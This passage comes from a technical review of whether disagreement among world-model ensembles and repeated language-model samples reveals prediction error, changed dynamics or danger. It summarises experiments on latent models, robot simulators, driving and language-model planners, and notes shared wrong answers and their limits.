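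One-step tests can therefore favour a model that is less accurate over a long rollout. In a related comparison, models that always trained on true previous states had 10% less error than rollout-trained models at the first step, but twice as much at 100 steps and five times as much at 368. A model can also be inaccurate even when small differences don't grow during the rollout. Of 17 simulators that did worse at 100 steps than predicting no change, 15 had a growth rate of zero or below for such differences.

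Models that work from images can drift quickly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three well-known designs on simple simulated tasks. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, rollouts from images left the true path within 30 control steps, or 0.6 seconds. For one design, TD-MPC2, predictions ten steps ahead accounted for 97% of the variation in the latent states when the model received exact positions and speeds, but only 30% when it received images. One cause was that the models recovered speeds poorly from images. Some of the agents still earned high rewards, so success at a task is not good evidence that the rollouts are accurate.

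### The attractor effect

In some latent models the drift has a direction. Dreamer, a widely used family of agents, relies on a *recurrent state-space model*, or RSSM. The RSSM uses each new image to correct its latent state, and the corrected state is called the *posterior*. During a rollout there are no new images, so the RSSM uses an uncorrected prediction of the state, called the *prior*.

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether disagreement tracks error in these rollouts. They used four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, running as a cheetah-like figure, hopping on one leg, and running on two legs. For each task, they trained one version of the model with continuous latent states and another with categorical ones, using five random seeds for each version. They then trained five additional networks to predict the next latent state and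 measured how much their predictions disagreed.

For each trained model, they chose ten familiar starting states, where the five networks disagreed least, and ten unfamiliar ones, where they disagreed most. They ran ten 50-step rollouts from each state. To measure the physical error, they decoded body-part positions from the imagined states and compared them with the positions the simulator produced under the same actions.

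The error grew during rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starts. Disagreement stayed low throughout the rollouts from familiar starts. It began high in those from unfamiliar starts, but soon fell to the same low level while the error kept growing. When the model could correct its state with real images, its predictions stayed accurate from familiar starts and improved from unfamiliar ones.

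Some of the fall in disagreement may come from how Berger and colleagues chose the unfamiliar states. They picked the highest values from a large pool, and extreme values tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. But this can't explain why disagreement did not rise with the error from the familiar starts, where it was low from the beginning.

Berger and colleagues attribute the pattern to an *attractor*, a region that draws rollouts towards it. They compressed the latent states to two dimensions and drew arrows showing how states typically move from one step to the next. Rollouts that began in unfamiliar states bent towards the main flow of arrows, where training data were plentiful. In the workshop, a rollout might begin with the robot at an odd angle and one wheel slipping. Each predicted state would then look a little more like ordinary driving, until the predicted robot was driving straight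 down a dry aisle. The models' predictions would agree, even though the real robot might be sliding towards the stairs.

A plausible reason is that training compares every predicted latent state with one that the encoder produced from a real recording. The network therefore learns to produce states that look recorded, with little training in how to represent situations that no recording shows. Berger and colleagues suspect that the design of such latent models causes the problem and that a better uncertainty estimate alone would not fix it, but they have not tested this.

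Berger and colleagues also compared the reward the model predicted with the reward the actions actually earned, and found that imagined rollouts systematically overestimated it. The agent collects its own training data as it improves, so the regions with plenty of data probably contain much successful behaviour. A rollout that drifts into them will look both certain and rewarding, so a planner that penalises disagreement will favour it.

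#### How strong the evidence is

For comparison, Berger and colleagues examined an ensemble that predicts a low-dimensional physical state, such as joint angles and speeds, for a similar running figure. Its rollout from an unfamiliar start became unstable, with large errors and high disagreement. This kind of failure is much easier to catch, because an engineer can see that the predictions are wrong and an alarm triggered by high disagreement would probably go off.

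The contrast is suggestive, but it comes from one low-dimensional model and one task. The evidence for the attractor is qualitative. It consists of pictures of flows for the best training run on each task, and Berger and colleagues present it as an observation rather than a definitive finding. The gap between error and disagreement is better supported, because they averaged it over 500 rollouts per setting. The tasks contained no hazards, so the study did not measure how often the effect makes an unsafe plan look safe.

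Other results suggest that the effect depends on the model. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found that imagined states moved towards the training data, but a test fixed in advance did not establish an attractor. Near the training data, disagreement ranked errors fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.68 (1 means two orderings match and 0 means they are unrelated). Away from the training data, the correlation was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Khan and Šiljak found that disagreement also ranked errors less well at longer horizons in Push-T, although disagreement kept rising and no attractor appeared.

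Low-dimensional models don't always fail visibly either. Singh's eight-step models work with body measurements instead of images, and they damp differences between rollouts. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) stabilises such models deliberately by normalising the network's internal features. If there are $k$ features and the output weights are $\mathbf W$, an expected rollout of $H$ steps can end no further from its start than

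$$H\sqrt{k}\,\|\mathbf W\|$$

This prevents exponential growth and limits how far the rollout travels, but the rollout can still go the wrong way. It also means that blow-up can no longer serve as a warning sign. The paper calls ensembles of five inadequate for long rollouts and uses 100 members, but extra members don't reveal an error that all members share.

### Right order, wrong size

A test on the quadruped model was more favourable to disagreement. In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) extended the Robotic World Model with an ensemble of five predictors, now called RWM-U. They trained a walking policy entirely inside the model, with a MOPO-style penalty on disagreement. They report that disagreement "closely follows the trend of the prediction error" and can therefore serve as a measure of trust.

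In November 2026, an independent reproduction, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026), tested this claim. Singh ran the model that Li and colleagues had released on their ten recorded episodes, which supply 20 separate rollouts. Over 100 steps, or two seconds of walking, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, so larger disagreement generally accompanied larger error.

Disagreement and error rise together partly because both tend to grow during a rollout, so even a step counter would correlate with the error. But from the eighth step on, disagreement ranked errors better than a step counter did. With the rollout and the depth both held fixed, the correlation was still 0.42, so disagreement carried information about the error beyond what those two factors provided.

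The spread was far too small. If errors follow a normal distribution and the spread is the right size, 68% of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the prediction. Over 100 steps, only 4.6% of outcomes did. To reach 68%, Singh would have had to multiply the spread by 6.6 at the first step, by 31 over 100 steps and by 42 over 368 steps.

#### What happens when every member gets the average

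Much of the growing gap comes from how the released code runs the ensemble. At each step, the code averages the five members' predictions and gives that average to all five as the starting point for the next step. Differences between the members therefore can't accumulate, and the spread at step 100 shows only how much they differ about a single step.

Suppose, for simplicity, that at every step all the ensemble members drift 1 centimetre to the left, and each adds its own independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. Suppose also that errors neither grow nor shrink once made. After 50 steps the average prediction is about 50 centimetres off. If the members restart from their average at each step, their spread is still 1 centimetre. If each member continues from its own last prediction, the independent errors accumulate and the spread reaches $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7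 centimetres, which is a better warning but still much smaller than the error.

Singh found the same partial fix. When each member of the released model followed its own rollout, the share of outcomes within one standard deviation rose from 4.6% to 33%, and the gap between spread and error shrank by about three quarters on a logarithmic scale.

Two other causes remain. The members share one recurrent network and differ only in their last layers, so 89% of each member's parameters are identical to the others'. The spread is also too small from the first step, when the squared error was already 174 times what the spread implied. Singh also trained fully separate models and gave each its own rollout. With three models, 48% of outcomes on unseen recordings fell within one standard deviation. With five, 60% did, but that test had only four rollouts.

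An engineer can also correct the spread afterwards with a separate multiplier for each horizon. Singh fitted the multipliers on nine episodes and tested them on the tenth. For the released model, this brought the share of outcomes within one standard deviation to within ten percentage points of 68% at every horizon tested. The corrected spread still understated how often larger errors occurred. At 100 steps, only 84% of outcomes fell within two standard deviations, instead of 95%. On episodes that the models had never seen, the multipliers often missed the target.

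#### One robot and one gait

The reproduction covers only simulated recordings of one robot trotting on flat ground. Nobody knows whether the released model was trained on these episodes. If it was, its results on new recordings could be worse, since Singh's models looked better calibrated at 100 steps on their training episodes than on new ones. The reproduction also did not include training a policy, so it could not show how much the wrong scale harms a robot's performance.

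Li and colleagues deployed a policy on a real robot, so a badly sized penalty can still be useful if someone tunes its weight. In their tests, policies trained with weights of 0.5 or less exploited the model and failed outside it, while weights of 2 or more made the robot too cautious.

Singh's later audit shows what can happen when the same penalty weight is used with a different ensemble. In a simulator trained on 6 million steps, the members disagreed more than those of the released model. The penalty outweighed any reward for walking, and the policy learned to end its imagined episodes at once, cutting their average length from 228 steps to one. Singh traced part of this failure to mistakes in building the simulator, so the audit doesn't establish how much of it came from the penalty's scale.

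### An obstacle that fades

A rollout can also go wrong when the model loses information about something it saw at the start. Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, using the driving simulator CARLA. Their car planned with an RSSM trained on 96,000 frames of expert driving, and they measured disagreement among an ensemble of five prediction heads.

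They trained a small classifier, or *probe*, to tell from the latent state whether there was an obstacle ahead. They took 100 sequences with an obstacle and 100 without, and applied the probe to the state the model formed from real images. They then had the model predict up to 15 steps ahead using the car's own planned actions, and applied the same probe to the predicted states. The table gives the probe's AUC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) and the difference between its average scores with and without an obstacle.

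| Steps imagined | AUC of the obstacle probe | Difference in average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (state formed from real images) | 0.85 | 4.89 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 3.59 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 3.01 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 2.54 |
| 15 | 0.71 | 2.11 |

A fading obstacle matters because the planner scores the imagined path rather than the real one. Suppose a stack of crates stands in the workshop aisle, twelve steps ahead of the robot. The latent state contains the crates at the start, but they have largely faded by the twelfth step of the rollout. The rollout therefore shows no collision, and driving straight through gets the highest possible score. An empty aisle is also the most common scene in the recordings, so all five models are likely to predict one.

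In CARLA, disagreement did not reveal that the model was losing information about obstacles. It was no higher in scenes that contained an obstacle. As a test for whether one was present, it had an AUC of 0.52 after one step and 0.51 after fifteen, where 0.5 is chance. Disagreement may still have tracked other errors, because a good ensemble might also agree about an obstacle that it remembered correctly. But even if disagreement had risen, it would have made the planner score a path slightly higher, because the scoring rule gave a small bonus for disagreement to encourage the car to seek information.

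The car avoided all 28 obstacles when Kwon and colleagues gave the planner the obstacles' coordinates, and none when they didn't. They also retrained the model and changed the scoring so that states formed from real images of obstacles scored far worse than clear ones, but the car still avoided none. This suggests that recognising the obstacle at the start was not enough. The comparison with and without coordinates doesn't prove that fading caused the failures, because removing the coordinates also removed several steering aids built on them.

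The measured fading may be partly an artefact too, because the probe was trained on states formed from real images and may work less well on imagined ones. Kwon and colleagues reply that a fixed difference between the two kinds of state would cause a single drop, not a steady decline. But the difference could itself grow as the rollout gets longer. They suggest training a probe on imagined states, which would settle this, but leave it to later work. The study describes a convincing mechanism, but it used only one trained model, three fixed routes and stationary obstacles, so it can't show how common the problem is.

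### Ranking errors and sizing them

An uncertainty estimate *ranks* errors well if predictions with higher uncertainty tend to be more wrong. It *sizes* them well if its magnitude is right, so that a range meant to contain 68% of outcomes contains about 68%. RWM-U's disagreement ranked errors well but did not size them well. Some engineering tasks need only the ranking, but others need the size.

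| Use of disagreement | What the use requires |
|---|---|
| Choosing which situations to record next | Ranking |
| Choosing the more reliable of two equally long plans | Ranking between plans, not just between early and late steps |
| Subtracting a penalty from the reward | Ranking, and a scale that stays steady along the rollout |
| Ending a rollout or calling a human above a threshold | Ranking, and a threshold set from real errors at that depth |
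| Deciding how far to stay from a pillar | Sizing |
| Keeping the chance of a collision below a limit | Sizing, including rare large errors |

An engineer could correct for a spread that was always ten times too small by making the penalty weight ten times larger, but a single weight can't correct for a factor that changes with the length of the rollout. If the workshop robot's ensemble had RWM-U's factors, a spread of 1 centimetre would correspond to 6.6 centimetres of error at the first step and 31 centimetres over a hundred steps. A weight tuned to the first step would then make the penalty on the longer rollout almost five times too small. Singh found that correcting the scale at each horizon did not change how rollouts ranked by total penalty. The error in scale therefore matters mainly when the planner weighs the penalty against something else, such as a shorter route to the bench.

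A safety margin depends on the spread having the right scale. Suppose a robot is predicted to pass a pillar with a clearance of 20 centimetres and a spread of 2 centimetres. A margin of two standard deviations is 4 centimetres, so the plan looks safe. But if the true scale of the error is 31 times the spread, or 62 centimetres, the robot could easily hit the pillar, even if the ensemble correctly ranks this plan as less certain than another.

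Even if disagreement ranks predictions well by error, it may not be a good guide to when a robot should observe its true state again. In the audit, Singh reset the quadruped model to the true state a limited number of times during a rollout. Resetting when disagreement was high left more error at 368 steps than resetting equally often on a fixed schedule.

Engineers can avoid much of the problem by keeping rollouts short. Training on longer rollouts and returning regularly to real observations also help, though *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* concludes that no current remedy eliminates compounding error. But Wang and colleagues point out that a hazard may lie beyond the last step of a short rollout. If the robot can reliably predict only one metre ahead but needs two metres to stop on oil, an accurate rollout can end without a fall at a point where the robot can no longer avoid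 one.

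## Does disagreement warn of a changed world or a coming collision?

A disagreement alarm can prevent a collision only if the models disagree more when their predictions get worse, and if their predictions are worst where collisions happen. Two studies from 2026 tested these conditions. In one, a simulated floor became slippery, and the models' error almost tripled while their disagreement fell. In the other, a planner that avoided disagreement collided somewhat more often than one that ignored it.

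### Changed inputs and changed dynamics

After training, the distribution of a model's inputs, $p(x)$, can change, and so can the rule for outcomes, $p(y \mid x)$. Here $x$ is what the model receives, such as recent images and a proposed action, and $y$ is what happens next.

*Changed inputs*, which statisticians call covariate shift, alter $p(x)$. If someone replaces the workshop's white lamps with yellow ones, every image looks different but the robot drives as before. *Changed dynamics*, a form of concept shift, alter $p(y \mid x)$. The oily aisle gives the robot the same latent state as a dry one, but when the robot steers left, it now goes straight ahead.

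A trained ensemble's spread depends only on its input, so write it as $d(x)$. Over many inputs,

$$\text{average disagreement} = \int d(x)\,p(x)\,dx$$

$$\text{average squared error} = \iint \left(\bar f(x)-y\right)^2 p(y \mid x)\,p(x)\,dy\,dx$$

where $\bar f(x)$ is the ensemble's average prediction. The rule for outcomes appears only in the second formula. If that rule changes and the inputs stay the same, the error can grow without limit while disagreement stays exactly where it was.

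In practice the inputs usually change soon, because a sliding robot sees the room from places it has never been. Changed dynamics can then indirectly raise or lower disagreement, depending on whether the models learned to make similar predictions for the new inputs. Near a stairwell, a warning that comes only after the robot has reached an unusual place may be too late.

### A slippery floor and a change of lighting

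Khan and Šiljak tested both kinds of change on Push-T, the block-pushing task, in a study dated 1 December 2026. They used DINO-WM as the world model, with an ensemble of three predictors. Each predictor received three consecutive frames, the action, and the pusher's position and velocity as numbers. Information about the block came only from the images.

The models predict latent states, which have no physical units, so Khan and Šiljak trained a probe to read the block's position from the latent state and measure errors in pixels. The simulator's frame is 512 pixels wide, and the T-shaped block is 120 pixels across, with limbs 30 pixels thick.

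The experiment used 200 pairs of rollouts for each change. Both rollouts in a pair had the same starting state and actions, but conditions changed partway through one of them. The models predicted one step ahead from the three latest real frames. These were the best conditions for disagreement to reveal a change, because an imagined rollout receives no new images, so a change midway can't affect its predictions. The table gives each quantity as a multiple of its value in the unchanged rollout.

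| Change | Error in the block's position | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor, on which the block keeps sliding after a push | 2.79 | 0.77 |
| Friction between pusher and block raised from 0 to 2 | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| A shove of 80 pixels, at the step when it happens | 11.2 | 1.00 |
| Different lighting, same physics | 1.04 | 1.13 |

The 1.04 for lighting comes from the probe misreading a relit image, since the block moved exactly as before. A fifth change, which made the pusher's arm sluggish, had no clear effect on either quantity.

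Khan and Šiljak also treated disagreement as an alarm, but it went off less often after the world changed than before. Disagreement exceeded the alarm's threshold in 5% of unchanged rollouts and only 2% of those on the slippery floor. Two steps after the shove, when the models' input included the displaced block, disagreement was 0.74 times its normal value and 3% of rollouts set off the alarm.

Movement does not explain why disagreement fell on the slippery floor. Disagreement usually rises with movement (rank correlation 0.57), and the block moved almost twice as far per step on the slippery floor, so disagreement should have risen. When Khan and Šiljak compared only steps with similar movement, disagreement was lower on the slippery floor in all five groups, by between 14% and 45%.

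Disagreement also fell as contact friction increased across a series of runs, but the same check showed that this was mostly because the block moved less. Khan and Šiljak therefore don't count those runs as evidence.

### Removing the motion from the input

The encoder largely removed the evidence of changed contact friction but kept much of the evidence of the slippery floor. A small classifier could recognise the slippery floor from the encoder's output with an AUC of 0.77, and the lighting change with an AUC of 1.00. The predictors could therefore have used information about the slippery floor.

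To find out whether they used it, Khan and Šiljak altered the two earlier frames and left the current frame and action alone. In one version they replaced both earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removes every sign of motion. In another they inserted frames from a different rollout. They tested both changes on the three ensemble members and on the version of DINO-WM its developers released, using 40 rollouts.

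On the slippery floor, the block typically moved 46 pixels and turned 17 degrees across three frames, so replacing the real frames with copies removed a lot of information. Yet the released model's median error barely changed, from 16.4 pixels with the real frames to 16.1 with the copies, and the members' latent error rose by less than 3%. Frames from a different rollout raised latent error more, by 6% to 65%, and raised disagreement by 24% to 28%.

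The predictors therefore used what the earlier frames showed but barely used the block's motion between them. This did little harm on a normal floor, where their median error was about 6 pixels, but they needed that motion to predict accurately on the slippery floor.

This explains why disagreement didn't rise, but not why it fell, and Khan and Šiljak did not test an explanation for the fall. A plausible explanation is that the models learned to predict that a block stays still when the pusher isn't touching it, as it does in the training data. They probably agree closely on that prediction. On the slippery floor, the block can keep sliding after the pusher has left it, and the models would then agree that it will stay where it is, even though it is moving.

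### How far the result reaches

Under the training conditions, disagreement was a useful guide to the error one step ahead. Across 9,400 predictions, its rank correlation with the error in pixels was 0.56, and it identified the worst quarter of predictions at each step with an AUC of 0.80. The correlation was partly due to the block's movement, but it was still 0.41 with movement held fixed.

The correlation fell to 0.22 by the fifteenth step of an imagined rollout. Starting the rollout from three real frames instead of one made no difference. A planner scores imagined rollouts, so it would mostly rely on the weaker signal.

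The main limitation is that the ensemble had little training. Its members received about 5% of the released model's training steps and a fifth of its episodes, and their prediction error was more than twice as large. Comparing within pairs cancels a uniform difference in the level of disagreement, but the alarm rates depend directly on that level. Weak training doesn't explain why the predictors ignored motion, since the released model ignored it too. But disagreement can't be measured with a single released model, so the study can't show how a fully trained ensemble would respond to the slippery floor.

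The probe was also imprecise, with a median error of 4.8 pixels in conditions where the block error was typically 7.9 pixels. The main result was stronger after correcting for this, with error on the slippery floor increasing 3.04 times instead of 2.79 times. The experiments cover one task and one family of world models, in a simulator with no randomness.

The lighting result is less secure than the slippery-floor result. Disagreement rose 13% under the lighting change, not much more than the 7% for the friction switch, and in a smaller check with different combinations of members, the responses to lighting and friction were indistinguishable. Unfamiliar actions are also changed inputs, but by the tenth step of a rollout they had raised disagreement by a factor of only 1.2, while the error rose by a factor of 2.6. The study gives good evidence that this ensemble failed to detect changed dynamics,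 and weaker evidence that it detected changed inputs.

### The same distinction on other tasks

A different line of work provides evidence that disagreement can detect changed inputs. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) presents a benchmark built around a simulated lunar lander. The benchmark introduces some faults that corrupt the recorded observations and others that change how the lander moves while an agent is flying it. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) extends the tests to six simulated tasks, with ten separately trained agents for each.

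Both studies compare the score in a faulty episode with the score at the same moment in a fault-free one. Otherwise, disagreement would seem better at detecting faults than it is, because it tends to drift during an episode even without a fault. In fault-free episodes of the lander benchmark, it distinguished late steps from early ones with an AUC of more than 0.6.

Four faults were suitable for all six tasks, and disagreement detected them with an average AUC of 0.86. Three corrupted the observations by adding noise, dropping readings or shifting all the values at once, and the fourth was a stuck actuator.

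The results were very different for a fault that multiplied every movement by a constant, as a change in friction or load might. The table compares disagreement with two other detectors on the three tasks where the researchers could control this fault well enough to include it. One of the two measures how far a state lies from the typical training state, without making predictions. The other measures the gap between a single model's prediction and the state that followed.

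| Task | Unfamiliarity of the state | Disagreement | Gap between prediction and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Acrobot, a two-link pendulum | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Breakout, a video game | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

In LunarLander and Acrobot, the states looked ordinary after the fault, and disagreement detected it barely better than guessing. Comparing predictions with outcomes did reveal that something was wrong. Disagreement did better in Breakout, where the fault altered the observations and made the states look unfamiliar. In all three tasks, disagreement performed about as well as the detector that only checks whether a state is unusual.

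Changed dynamics can lead to changed inputs, as happened with the stuck actuator in the lander benchmark. The best detector for this fault, with an AUC of 0.92, estimates how common a state was in the training data. Mittag and colleagues explain that the fault soon pushed the lander into unusual states. Because the detector responds to these states, it can give a warning only after the lander has gone off course.

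An input can also change and still look normal. When a fault delayed the observations by a few steps, each one still showed a state the agent could plausibly have been in. Disagreement then had an AUC of 0.52 in LunarLander and 0.49 in Breakout, where 0.5 is chance. Disagreement can therefore reveal a change only if the change makes the input unfamiliar to the models.

### Predictable collisions

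Even if disagreement tracked prediction error perfectly, it could be a poor guide to danger, because some collisions are easy to predict. Suppose the workshop robot has two possible routes. One runs over smooth concrete straight into the corner of a shelf, and the models' predictions of its path are correct and agree to within a centimetre. The other crosses a loose rubber mat, where the predictions differ by ten centimetres, but the nearest obstacle is three metres away. A penalty on disagreement favours the route into the shelf.

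Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested such a penalty in a simulated arena ten metres square. A robot had to reach a goal among eight fixed and four moving obstacles, which it detected with a laser scanner (lidar). At each step, the planner sampled 50 sequences of ten actions and chose the one with the lowest cost,

$$\text{cost} = \text{predicted distance to the goal} + \lambda \times \text{risk}$$

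plus a small charge for large actions. Wang kept the world model and planner the same and compared four measures of risk on the same 200 episodes:

- Disagreement came from an ensemble of three models.
- A learned collision predictor estimated the chance of a collision at each step. Wang trained this small network on about 50,000 past steps, labelled by whether the next step ended in a collision.
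- Time to collision was the number of predicted steps before any obstacle came within 0.4 metres.
- Minimum lidar distance was the shortest distance to any obstacle along the predicted path.

The table shows the share of episodes that ended in a collision.

| Measure of risk | No penalty | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Learned collision predictor | 26% | 16% | 14% |
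| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Minimum lidar distance | 26% | 4% | 1% |

To explain the rise, Wang compared disagreement with closeness to the nearest obstacle in about 50,000 states the robot had visited. The correlation was only 0.11 overall, 0.21 near fixed obstacles, and −0.06 near moving ones, where the risk was greatest. Wang argues that the models were least certain in open areas with few recordings, whereas obstacles became predictable once the scanner had detected them. Avoiding uncertainty could then push the robot out of open space and into narrow gaps.

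The ensemble's design suggests a simpler explanation. According to Wang's description, each member received the robot's position, heading, speeds and action, and predicted the robot's position, heading and speeds one step later. The inputs did not include the obstacles, which were in new places in every episode, so disagreement about the robot's motion could not directly reflect where the obstacles were.

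#### How strong the collision evidence is

The collision rate rose from 26% to 34%, or from 52 to 68 collisions in 200 episodes. In two independent samples of that size, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 8% of the time. The episodes were paired, so a paired test might be more decisive, but Wang reports one only for the comparison between disagreement and the learned predictor. The result is better evidence that the penalty failed to help than that it did harm. The 26% baseline is also unexplained, since it matches none of the collision rates for the paper's four world models without a penalty (12%, 14%, 18% and 38%).

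A more basic problem is that the cost function had no term for obstacles when $\lambda$ was zero, so the planner had to use disagreement as its measure of danger. MOPO, by contrast, subtracts its penalty from a predicted reward, which can already account for crashes. Wang's experiment shows that disagreement is a poor substitute for a collision term, but it doesn't test whether adding disagreement to one helps. It's also unclear whether these collisions count as planning hallucinations, since neither the unpenalised planner nor the one using disagreement checked whether a path was safe.

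The missing term may also explain why better world models barely reduced collisions. Training one of the models on 400 episodes instead of 25 cut its prediction error by a factor of 3.4 but lowered the collision rate only from 16% to 14%. Predicting the robot's position more accurately can't prevent collisions if the planner's score doesn't account for obstacles at that position.

Minimum lidar distance had an AUC of 1.00 against the collision label, but that result is almost guaranteed because the simulator records a collision when the robot comes within five centimetres of an obstacle. The distance calculation also used the obstacles' current positions, which the disagreement measure did not have.

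The learned predictor would be more useful in practice because engineers could train one without first knowing which measurement defines a failure. It roughly halved the collision rate and had an AUC of 0.97. But its inputs, as described, were again only the robot's own state and action. Those inputs should not be enough to predict collisions so well when the obstacles are in new places each time. The description may omit an input, or the score may have another cause, so the 14% figure needs to be replicated.

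Wang limits the conclusion to settings where the robot sees only part of its surroundings and a small change in path can determine whether it crashes. Wang acknowledges that uncertainty penalties behave more sensibly in simpler settings.

#### Testing a signal before using it

Wang also recommends testing any proposed risk signal on recorded situations with known outcomes. Engineers would measure how well the signal predicts the bad outcomes and reject it if the absolute correlation is below 0.3 or the AUC is below 0.65. Disagreement would have failed this test, with a correlation of 0.11 and an AUC of 0.60.

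The check is sensible and takes little effort, but it should also require the correlation to be positive. A rule based only on the correlation's size would accept a signal with a correlation of −0.5, and a penalty on that signal would steer the robot towards danger. The recordings also have to include the conditions that matter. A signal could pass on months of dry-floor driving and still fail on oil, so Wang advises repeating the check against new outcomes while the system is in use.

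### Where disagreement still works

The slippery floor and the arena expose different weaknesses, and fixing one would not fix the other. At the concrete pillar, the workshop robot's models predict a clearance of 0.80 metres, but the robot will hit the pillar. Minimum lidar distance, the best signal in Wang's test, would be calculated from the same predicted path and would therefore rate it as safe. Even a perfect measure of prediction error would give no warning about the shelf, because the models predict that collision correctly. A planner therefore needs a term for danger in its score and a separate check on whether its predictions still hold.

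Disagreement can help with that second check when a scene looks unfamiliar to the models, the prediction covers only a few steps and the rules of motion haven't changed. Vakalis found that disagreement also tended to be higher where errors were larger in newly trained models of two other designs, on a simulated running task. Its rank correlation with the error at the end of a rollout was 0.78 for TD-MPC2 and 0.42 for LeWorldModel, which learns from video without any reward.

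Vakalis then combined disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data. The combination had slightly improved the ranking in the models used to develop it, but it lowered the correlations in the new models to 0.76 and 0.39. Engineers should therefore retest such a combination on each new kind of model, and use disagreement alone until the combination passes.

Neither version can detect a change that leaves the models' inputs looking the same. To detect such a change, the robot has to compare a prediction with what actually happened. The difference between them, called the residual, doubled on Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor while disagreement fell. But the robot can compute the residual only after it has taken the step.

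## Do language-model planners agree on the same wrong plan?

Language-model planners can agree on the same wrong plan, and shared errors are common in the tasks researchers have measured. Most of those tasks are exam questions, true-or-false claims and short programs, so the rate of shared errors in plans is largely inferred from other kinds of tasks.

### How a language model plans

A language-model planner reads the task and the record of what has happened so far, then writes the next steps. Often it also writes what it predicts each step will do, so it serves as its own world model.

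*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes an agent that had to repair the settings of Postfix, a mail server. The model predicted that Postfix would decide where to route a message before checking that the recipient existed. Postfix actually checks the recipient first, so the agent tried useless fixes until it ran out of time. After further training to predict how such environments behave, the model got the order right and changed the correct setting. On a set of command-line tasks, this training raised the share of correct predictions from 69.9% to 78.3%.

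Gaps in the training data matter for language models too, as they did in the example of the dry workshop floor. *MLE-World* (2026), which trains a language model to predict what machine-learning programs will output, reports that a model trained only on clean runs is least accurate on faulty programs, where accuracy matters most for the search. Wrong predictions can also be worse than none. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) cites studies in which agents chose better actions when they saw the true outcomes, but sometimes did worse with a model's predictions than with no simulation.

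Engineers can build something like an ensemble by sampling one model repeatedly, asking several different models for a plan, or having several models judge one plan. They then treat agreement as confidence. *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (2026), for example, selects plans whose evaluations stay stable across agents with different information, because a plan's feasibility can't usually be verified at planning time.

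Suppose an agent writes a script to free disk space on the workshop's file server. The script runs the company's own clean-up tool with the setting "older than 30". In most such tools the number means days, but in this one it means hours. An engineer samples twenty reviews of the script, and all of them predict that it will delete only files more than 30 days old. The script then deletes last week's backups. A model from another company would probably make the same prediction, because it learned from much the same public documentation. If the engineer treats agreement as low uncertainty, the script meets all three conditions for a planning hallucination.

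### Agreement between samples

Repeated samples from one model share every weight and differ only in the random choice of words. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a *self-consistent error* as a wrong answer whose meaning the model repeats in all 15 further samples. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites that study's results for semantic entropy, a detector that measures how much the samples vary in meaning. Its AUC was 0.88 for errors that varied between samples and 0.46 for self-consistent ones, slightly worse than guessing. Self-consistent errors show no variation, so the detector gives them a higher certainty score than many correct answers.

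*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports a larger audit of how often high-agreement answers are wrong. In it, 53 participants in a graduate computing course drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Samples from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often and were slightly more accurate. When participants asked GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step, 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 39% without that request.

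These models date from April 2025 and are much weaker than today's, so the 48% is not an estimate for a current planner. The participants also wrote their own prompts and didn't record exact model versions. In a small rerun with recorded versions, GPT-4.1's outputs again matched each other more often than the mini model's did, at the same accuracy.

Althoubi tested whether reasoning helps, using two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning. The weights are the same in both modes, so only the reasoning differs. The test measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem match. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, the chance that two of them match is

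$$\sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If six samples are wrong, four with the answer 12 and two with the answer 15, this is $(12+2)/30$, or 0.47.

Reasoning raised the chance in all ten comparisons, which covered five benchmarks and two model sizes. For the larger model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the chance rose from 0.30 to 0.49. The increase persisted when Althoubi counted only problems that the model often got wrong both with and without reasoning. But reasoning also made errors rarer, cutting the average share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct from 37% to 14%. A planner that reasons is therefore likely to make fewer mistakes, but repeated sampling is less likely to expose the ones that remain.

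Weighting each vote by the model's confidence didn't help. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark clearly beat a plain majority vote. When the smaller Qwen3 model gave its answer a high probability, the answer was more likely to be right with reasoning off but more likely to be wrong with reasoning on.

### Agreement between models

Different models often share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, according to the summary in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). If they had picked wrong answers at random on a four-option question, they would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated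 connection, matched on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 openly available models from five families judge the same claims. They call it *false agreement* when two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the rate of false agreement is

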